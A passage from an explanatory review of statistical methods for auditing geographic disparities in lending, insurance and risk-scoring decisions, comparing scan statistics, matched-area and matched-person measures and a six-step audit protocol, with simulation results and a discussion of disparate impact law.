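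To find the margin, the auditor resamples the people in the data with replacement many times. For each resample, she records how far each group's estimated disparity moves, scaled to allow for group size, and keeps the largest movement. She sets the margin so that 95% of these largest movements fall within it. In the area where the lender approved 40 of 100 people, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. If covering every candidate area required a margin of three standard errors instead of the usual two, she could be confident that the approval rate there was below 55%, at least five points under the overall 60%.

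The method can also certify that no group does badly. Cherian and Candès tested it on a model whose prediction ranges should contain the right answer 90% of the time, using 4,000 artificial data points spread along a line. They certified with 95% confidence that the ranges were right at least 80.2% of the time in every stretch of a certain length. The theory also covers rectangles, so an auditor could certify every rectangle on a map. A scan that finds nothing doesn't give this assurance, because it may have had too little data to detect a problem.

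The bounds are less precise for small groups. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, halving a group that makes up at least 1% of the data makes its margin about 1.4 times as wide, as expected. Below 1%, halving the group makes the margin four times as wide. A typical ZIP code contains far less than 1% of a national lender's customers, so its bounds would be too wide to be useful. The auditor can lower the 1% threshold or audit one city at a time. The guarantee is also only approximate in small samples. In one simulation, bounds that should all have held together in 90% of trials did so in 81 to 85% of trials with up to 400 observations, and in 88% with 1,600.

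For an auditor who only wants a list of places to investigate, Cherian and Candès propose a looser standard, the false discovery rate. It limits the expected share of wrong entries on the list, for example to 10%, rather than the chance of any error. A regulator with a list of 60 districts should expect about six false alarms, which is acceptable if someone will look into each district. They proved that the limit holds for groups that don't overlap and for yes-or-no outcomes, in each case with a target known in advance. In the COMPAS data, they looked for groups in which the tool wrongly rated people as high risk at least five percentage points more often than average, and flagged most of the groups of people under 25.

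### People with several places

Lettich and colleagues, who object to giving each person a single location, scan over the sets of places that people frequent. Their method has five steps:

1. From each person's movement record, pick out the stops, meaning stays of at least ten minutes within 50 metres.
2. Lay 40 square grids over the city, with eight cell sizes from 50 to 1,000 metres and five positions for each.
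3. For each grid, count the days on which the person stopped in each cell, and keep the eight cells with the most days.
4. List every combination of cells that at least one person's eight cells contain.
5. For each combination, compare the people who share it with everyone else, using the same log-likelihood ratio as before.

For example, if three people frequent cells {A, B}, {A, B, C} and {A, D}, the combination {A, B} defines a group containing the first two. Eight cells give up to 255 combinations per person on each grid, so there are very many candidate groups, and the cells in a combination need not be close together. To test significance, the team shuffles the actual decisions among people 999 times instead of redrawing them, which keeps the number of approvals fixed. It rejects fairness if the p-value is at most 0.01, which means that at most nine of the shuffled data sets match or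 exceed the real maximum. If everyone has only one location, the method reduces to the scan of Sacharidis and colleagues.

Lettich and colleagues criticise that earlier scan because nobody had measured how often it detects a disparity or how accurately it locates one. They find this understandable, since the scan uses Kulldorff's statistic unchanged, but say it is still unclear how well the scan copes with changes in boundaries. They also object that Sacharidis and colleagues gave no principled guidance on the size of the areas. The mortgage data cannot show how well the scan performs, because nobody knows which areas the bank really treated differently.

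To test the method against a known answer, the team simulated ten days of movements by 100,000 people in a part of Atlanta about 4.7 by 4.8 kilometres. They chose a group who had all stopped in the same places, gave its members worse or better outcomes than everyone else, and checked whether the method found them. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. The table gives results for groups who shared two places, combining the evidence from all 40 grids. The last two columns are averages over only the data sets in which the method detected a disparity.

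| Gap in positive rate | People in the group | Disparity detected | Share of the group found | Share of flagged people who were in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 400 | 45% | 67% | 60% |
| 30 points | 400 | 94% | 82% | 35% |
| 40 points | 400 | 99.8% | 93% | 19% |
| 60 points | 400 | 100% | 99% | 7% |
| 40 points | 200 | 90% | 77% | 38% |
| 40 points | 600 | 100% | 98% | 14% |

The method is excellent at detecting gaps of 30 percentage points or more. But it missed more than half of the 20-point gaps, the size of the gap in Lettich and colleagues' example of the lender (40% approval against 60%). If a combination of cells matched the group of 400 exactly, those rates would give a log-likelihood ratio of about 32. Most combinations probably mix some of the group with other people, which lowers the ratio, and the ratio has to exceed the best score that chance produces among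 all the candidates.

The method is much better at detecting the group than at locating it, and it locates the group less precisely when the gap is larger. Judging by the figures, it flagged roughly 1,900 people to find about 370 of the 400 when the gap was 40 points, and roughly 6,000 people when the gap was 60 points. When the disparity is that strong, even a combination that includes only a few members of the group becomes significant, so the method also flags everyone else who shares it.

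Grid cells of 400 to 800 metres usually detected the most disparities, while cells of 50 to 200 metres usually flagged fewer unaffected people. When the group shared only one place, smaller cells detected more disparities. Lettich and colleagues conclude that no single grid is best. They suggest combining all the grids to decide whether there is a disparity, then outlining the affected areas with the largest cells and narrowing them down with smaller ones.

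They tried this on one of their data sets, chosen at random, without looking at the answer. The search found three areas that roughly covered the four regions the affected people had in common. It also flagged places outside those regions, which the team defends by noting that many of the affected people regularly stopped there too. But an investigator who went to those places would find nothing that had led to the unfavourable decisions.

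Every data set in the tests contained a disparity, so they don't show how often the method raises a false alarm, although the shuffling should keep this to about 1%. Lettich and colleagues did not run the earlier scans on the same data, because those can't handle several places per person, so the accuracy of a scan by home address is still unknown. Their method also ignores the order in which people visit places. An auditor would need a record of each person's movements and the model's decision about that person. Lettich and colleagues knew of no real data that suited their tests, and anyone who collected such data would hold a detailed record of where people worship, shop and sleep.

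## How can an audit tell an unjustified difference from a legitimate one?

Incomes and risks cluster geographically, so a lender that ignores location can still fail a spatial scan. The lender in the earlier example approved 40 of 100 applicants in one district and 62% of applicants elsewhere, which gave a log-likelihood ratio of 9.0. Suppose its only rule is to approve everyone who earns more than $40,000, and 40 of the district's applicants do. The ratio is still 9.0, because the scan uses only decisions and locations. Jafta and colleagues point out that if "fair" means no spatial variation, the rate at which an audit finds unfairness measures how strongly harmless differences cluster.

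The obvious repair is to compare like with like. An auditor could require equal approval rates only among applicants who share the same legitimate characteristics, L:

P(D = 1 | L = l, A = a) = P(D = 1 | L = l, A = b), for all areas a and b and every value l.

With income as L, the lender passes everywhere, but the result can depend on what someone chooses to include in L. The Philadelphia Fed's *Mortgage Fairness Explorer* accompanies a working paper that applies six definitions of fairness to American mortgage lending and concludes that how fair the market looks depends crucially on the definition.

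### Disparate impact and its justification

American discrimination law has long had to separate justified differences from unjustified ones. Saxena and colleagues explain that it recognises disparate treatment, which depends on intent, and disparate impact, which depends on outcomes. A disparate impact case usually has three stages. The claimant first shows that a particular practice harms a protected group more than others. The defendant must then show that the practice serves a legitimate need. Even if it does, the claimant can win by showing that a less harmful practice would serve the need about as well.

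Comparing neighbourhoods can help only with the first stage. A lender that refuses people with low incomes will probably pass the second, since income predicts repayment. A lender that scores applicants by ZIP code would have to explain what the ZIP code adds, and might then fail the third stage if incomes and debts alone predicted default nearly as well.

Protected groups also differ from state to state. According to Saxena and colleagues, 15 states protect people from housing discrimination based on their source of income, such as a housing voucher, but federal law does not. The same gap between neighbourhoods could therefore support a claim in one state but not in another.

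Since 2025 the federal government has been retreating from disparate impact, and the changes at the consumer finance and bank regulators are part of that retreat. In September 2026 the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states responded with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They say that the government has falsely called long-standing protections "illegal" in executive orders, agency memoranda and grant terms. They argue that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed, and that state laws remain in force regardless. They say only that justification depends on context, so the needs of a particular business might justify unequal effects in hiring.

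The attorneys general are parties to this dispute, and their guidance creates no new rights. But their position on the statutes is well supported, since an executive order can't repeal them. The federal government can stop looking for violations, which would leave that work to states and private claimants. Of the four states whose car insurance prices ProPublica examined, California and Illinois signed the guidance, and Texas and Missouri did not.

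### Matching areas

*Legally-Compliant Spatial Fairness Framework* (Saxena, Mathur and Shahabi, 2025) builds the legal distinction into the scan. As Lettich and colleagues describe the method, the auditor lays one or more grids over the map and summarises the people in each cell by their protected attributes and, separately, by their other attributes. She then looks for pairs of cells that are similar in the other attributes but different in the protected ones, and tests whether their outcomes differ. The test uses a version of the scan statistic that compares the two cells with each other instead of with the rest of the map.

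Suppose two cells have 200 applicants each, with similar incomes and debts. One cell is 10% Black and the other 80%. The lender approves 140 applicants in the first cell (70%) and 110 in the second (55%). Under a single approval rate for both cells, that rate would be 250 of 400, or 62.5%. The natural ratio for the pair is

LLR = (140 ln 0.70 + 60 ln 0.30 + 110 ln 0.55 + 90 ln 0.45) − (250 ln 0.625 + 150 ln 0.375) = −259.8 + 264.6 = 4.8.

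For one pair chosen in advance, chance would produce a ratio this high about 2 times in 1,000. But even a grid of 100 cells has 4,950 pairs, so the auditor again needs simulated maps to set a cut-off. The income-only lender from the start of this section would mostly avoid being flagged, because its low-approval district has no match among richer cells.

The result of comparing similar areas depends on how the audit measures similarity. Lettich and colleagues object that similarity measures have to be designed for each task and may require deep knowledge of the field. A strict measure leaves few pairs to compare in a segregated city, where few Black and white areas have the same incomes. A loose measure pairs areas with different incomes, which could explain a gap in their predictions. Areas with the same average income can also differ in how many residents qualify for a loan. If everyone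 in one area earns $50,000, while half the residents of another earn $20,000 and half earn $80,000, a lender with a $40,000 minimum approves everyone in the first area and half the people in the second.

Lettich and colleagues add that someone could still gerrymander the cells. Two of their objections to the earlier scan also apply here, because Saxena, Mathur and Shahabi give no principled guidance on cell size and did not measure how well the test detects or locates a disparity. Without those measurements, a regulator can't tell how much weight to give a finding or the absence of one.

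The method also needs each person's protected attributes, which in the United States mostly limits it to mortgage records. The public version of these records lacks credit scores, so two cells that look alike may differ in credit scores.

### Matching people instead of areas

*B-Fair*, the first of two related papers from a team in Pretoria, compares individuals instead of cells. It uses a three-part measure to test whether people with similar qualifications do worse when they live in places with a larger minority population.

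The first is a set of "merit" features, such as income, from which the auditor removes the effect of location. A statistical model splits each recorded feature into an overall average, a local effect that varies smoothly over the map, and a remainder that belongs to the person. Only the remainder counts:

stripped feature = recorded feature − (overall average + local effect).

The second is a weight for each pair of people, which is larger the more alike they are:

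w = exp(−d² ÷ h²).

Here d is the distance between two people's stripped features, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations between features, and h sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows. People with identical stripped features get a weight of 1, and people at distance h get 0.37.

The third is the difference in minority share, |π₁ − π₂|, where π is the estimated probability that a resident of that exact location belongs to the protected group. The score is a weighted average over all pairs:

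T = Σ w × |π₁ − π₂| × V ÷ Σ w.

V is the gap between the two people's outcomes if the one in the higher-minority place did worse, and zero otherwise. *B-Fair* also defines a version that counts gaps in either direction.

In an invented example, Ana earns $65,000 and lives in an area that is 20% minority, with an average income of $60,000. Ben and Carla live in an area that is 70% minority, with an average income of $40,000. Ben earns $45,000 and Carla earns $55,000. Their stripped incomes are +$5,000 for Ana and Ben and +$15,000 for Carla. The lender approves Ana and Carla and refuses Ben. If the standard deviation is $10,000 and h is 1, the pairs contribute as follows.

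| Pair | Distance | Weight | Difference in minority share | Did the person in the higher-minority area do worse? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Ana and Carla | 1 | 0.37 | 0.5 | No, same result | 0 |
| Ben and Carla | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | Same area | 0 |

The score is 0.5 ÷ 1.74, or 0.29.

Ana earns $20,000 more than Ben, but the audit treats them as equals. A lender would say that she is the better risk, and a court hearing a disparate impact claim would probably accept that. Jafta and colleagues think people shouldn't gain or lose from the advantages of their area, and they say that a regulator who disagrees must say so before the audit starts. Their principle is much stricter than the law, and anyone who reads this method's results needs to know that.

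The measure also misses two kinds of disparity. It can't detect a lender treating Black applicants worse than white applicants on the same street, because neighbours have the same π. It also can't detect a disadvantage that doesn't vary with minority share, such as low scores for a remote farming district with an average ethnic mix.

### A distribution in place of a score

An auditor doesn't know the true minority share at every point on the map, or the true local effect on incomes. *B-Fair* therefore uses Bayesian statistics to represent this uncertainty as a probability distribution, called the posterior. It draws many plausible versions of the minority-share map and the stripped features from the posterior, then recomputes the pairs and the score for each. The audit finds unfairness if the score exceeds a threshold τ in nearly all the versions. The threshold comes from scores computed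 after random shuffling.

*B-Fair* applies this to ProPublica's car insurance data for Chicago. (The abstract calls the data a "recidivism dataset", but the analysis concerns premiums.) Each observation is one insurer's liability premium for the standard driver in one ZIP code. The only merit feature is the state's figure for losses per insured car, and a ZIP code counts as minority if less than half its residents are non-Hispanic white.

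With a single best estimate of the minority-share map, the score was 0.0037, just below the threshold of 0.00372 (p = 0.068), so the test was inconclusive. Across 500 versions of the map, the average score was 0.0040, and 95% of the scores fell between 0.0039 and 0.0041. All 500 scores exceeded the threshold, and the paper concludes that the data are incompatible with there being no spatial disparity. It estimates the premium gap at $59 a policy, compared with $32 from the single map.

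That conclusion doesn't follow, because uncertainty about the map alone raises the score. If two areas are both 60% minority, but each estimate is equally likely to be 55% or 65%, the average difference between the estimates is zero. The formula uses the average absolute difference, which is 5 points. Scores from many uncertain maps will therefore tend to exceed the score from one averaged map, even for a fair insurer. The threshold should rise too, but the paper compares both scores with the same 0.00372. The team's second paper says that a threshold has to come from the same summary as the score it is compared with.

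There are other reasons for caution. Removing location from the loss figures apparently had no effect, since the adjusted figures had a correlation of 1 with the originals, which is possible only if the subtraction shifted every figure by the same amount or changed their scale. The estimated minority share ranged only from 50% to 73%, although some Chicago ZIP codes include largely white areas such as Lake View. *B-Fair* itself says that it compares more minority-concentrated ZIP codes with less concentrated ones, not minority ones with white ones. It also claims that its method withstands the objection about ZIP code boundaries, but the premiums and losses are ZIP code figures, and fitting a smooth surface to them can't recover the differences within each ZIP code.

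*B-Fair* equates its gap, 11 to 12% of the median premium, with ProPublica's finding that 33 of 34 Illinois insurers charged at least 10% more in minority areas. That finding covers the whole state, and only 8 of the 34 charged that much more within Chicago. The inconclusive result is more believable.

### The six-step protocol

The team's second paper deals more fully with whether a difference is legitimate. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the EU's AI Act requires makers of credit-scoring systems to look for biases, but Jafta and colleagues complain that such laws give little guidance on how to judge the evidence. They propose six steps, two of which are value judgments.

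| Step | Who does it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare who is comparable with whom | Regulator, with experts and the people affected | The audit compares people who differ in legitimate ways, or counts local advantage as merit |
| 2. Declare how much outcomes may vary over the map in a fair system | Regulator, before seeing any outcomes | Harmless clustering passes for discrimination, or discrimination passes for harmless clustering |
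| 3. Estimate minority shares and local effects without using the outcomes | Auditor | The outcomes influence who gets compared with whom |
| 4. Compute the disparity as a distribution | Auditor | A single score hides its uncertainty |
| 5. Compare it with simulated fair outcomes in the same city | Auditor | The threshold comes from a place with a different geography |
| 6. Report the verdict together with the declarations | Auditor | Nobody can check the verdict or compare it with others |

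Step 5 is necessary because even a fair system scores above zero. If two equally qualified people each have a 50% chance of refusal, there is a 25% chance that the one in the higher-minority area is refused and the other is not. If the minority shares of the two areas differ by 40 percentage points, such a pair adds 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 to the expected score (before weighting). If they differ by 10 points, it adds 0.025. A fair lender will therefore score about four times as high in the more segregated city, so no single threshold can work for both cities.

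The declaration in step 2 takes the form of a model of a fair system:

log-odds of refusal = constant + effect of stripped features + smooth surface over the map.

The surface consists of rounded bumps on a grid of r by r points. With r = 2, the bumps sit at the corners of the map, so the test allows a fair system to show only broad trends across the city. With r = 6, there is a bump every fifth of the city's width, so the test also allows variation between districts. The model excludes minority share. The auditor fits the model to the city's actual decisions, uses the fitted probabilities to redraw everyone's outcome 499 times, and computes the score each time. The p-value comes from the real score's rank, as in the scan, and the system fails if it is 0.05 or less.

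Jafta and colleagues chose two of the simulated cities to illustrate what this changes, so these cities are not typical cases. A threshold borrowed from other cities gives the wrong result for both.

| | City A (fair) | City B (unfair) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Borrowed threshold | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
| Verdict with the borrowed threshold | Unfair | Not unfair |
| Average score of a fair system in this city | 0.0455 | 0.0363 |
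| The city's own threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| p-value | 0.31 | 0.018 |
| Verdict with the city's own threshold | Not unfair | Unfair |

### How often the audit is wrong

Nobody knows for certain whether a real lender is fair, so the team measured error rates on simulated cities. Each has 800 residents on a square map, 35% of them from a protected group that is concentrated in some areas. In some cities, outcomes also cluster for harmless reasons, on about the same spatial scale as the protected group. In the unfair cities, a bad outcome becomes more likely as the local minority share rises. Someone with a 50% chance of refusal would have a 65% chance in an area where the minority share was 50 percentage points higher. Most results come from about 500 cities per setting.

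When only the protected group and the merit features clustered, every version of the audit wrongly flagged about 5% of fair cities or fewer, as intended. When there was other, harmless clustering, an auditor who assumed that only merit affects outcomes in a fair system flagged 15.9% of fair cities, even though she knew the true merit and minority shares. An auditor with the true model of the fair system, which no real auditor would have, flagged 5.3%.

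The choice of r in the fair model then sets the balance between false alarms and missed cases. In the next table, the auditor again knows the true merit and minority shares. The last column adjusts each version to flag exactly 5% of fair cities.

| r | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities flagged | Unfair cities flagged, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 46.6% | 48.0% |
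| 4 | 3.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 14.6% | 26.8% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 11.0% | 24.6% |

An audit that uses a coarse surface mistakes harmless clustering for discrimination. A fine surface can match where the protected group lives so closely that it absorbs the disparity the audit is looking for. r = 2 appeared better than r = 3 only because of its false alarms, and the team used r = 3 for the rest.

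Next they tested the borrowed threshold on cities with harmless clustering. They had set it so that 5% of fair cities without such clustering would exceed it.

| | Borrowed threshold | Calibrated on the same city |
|---|---|---|
| Fair cities flagged, true merit and minority shares known | 21.0% | 6.2% |
| Fair cities flagged, both estimated from data | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Unfair cities flagged, both known | 68.4% | 43.8% |
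| Unfair cities flagged, both estimated | 27.4% | 22.4% |

The borrowed threshold fails because harmless clustering sometimes lines up by chance with the areas where the protected group lives. Clustering barely changes the average score of fair cities (0.0424 without it, 0.0439 with it), but it makes their scores vary much more, and cities where the two patterns line up exceed the threshold. Larger samples did not fix the problem. In a separate run, the borrowed threshold flagged 25.0% of fair cities with 400 residents and 17.8% of those with 1,600.

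More data can make the recommended method worse. With r = 3, it wrongly flagged 5.0% of fair cities with 400 residents, 6.8% with 800 and 10.2% with 1,600. The smooth surface only approximates the real clustering, and the mismatch is easier to detect in a bigger sample. A national lender has far more than 1,600 customers in a large city, so an r that works in these simulations could produce many false alarms in practice.

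The more serious weakness is that the audit misses most unfair cities. It finds only 22.4% of them when the auditor has to estimate merit and minority shares, as any real auditor would. If 100 of 1,000 lenders were unfair, the audit would flag about 22 of them and 31 of the 900 fair ones, so more than half of the flagged lenders would be fair. Among the lenders that passed, 8% would be unfair, compared with 10% of all lenders. Jafta and colleagues accept that a pass is weak evidence of fairness and say that reports should state this.

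The calibrated audit detects 43.8% of unfair cities when given the true merit and minority shares, but only 22.4% when it has to estimate them. Jafta and colleagues attribute this drop to the minority shares. The model estimates these from the residents in the sample, which pulls them towards the city average and shrinks the score by about a fifth. Auditors in countries with a detailed census might do better by using its figures, though the team did not test this.

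### Why the data cannot decide

Suppose a lender refuses comparable applicants more often in the west of a city, where most of the city's minority residents live. The lender may be responding to a real rise in missed payments after a large employer there closed, or its staff may distrust the area. The incomes, addresses, minority shares and decisions are the same in both cases, so any statistic calculated from them is the same too.

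Repayment records might distinguish these two explanations, if the lender had made enough loans in the west. They wouldn't settle a case like the leaking roofs, where the west really is riskier because lenders refused it credit for decades. Jafta and colleagues therefore want the regulator to declare what is legitimate instead of having the auditor estimate it.

Their declaration is an odd way to express that judgement, however, because r sets the scale at which a fair system may vary but not the reasons it may vary. With r = 3 the bumps are half a city's width apart, so part of any disadvantage that covers a whole side of the city counts as legitimate, whatever caused it. Segregation in American cities often has that shape, as in Chicago, where the minority population is concentrated on the South and West Sides. A regulator could instead put named causes into the fair model, such as local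 unemployment or claims per car. This would be closer to the second stage of a disparate impact case, where the defendant has to say what need the practice serves. It would also bring back the problem with ProPublica's loss data, because a poorly measured cause explains too little of the disparity and the remaining gap looks like discrimination.

The timing of the declaration matters as much as its form, since the choice of r can change the verdict. Jafta and colleagues recommend recording it in a time-stamped plan, as medical researchers do before a clinical trial, and publishing the verdicts for the next coarser and finer surfaces. City B, which fails at r = 3, might pass with a finer surface, and the regulator would then have to defend its choice of scale to the lender and the residents.
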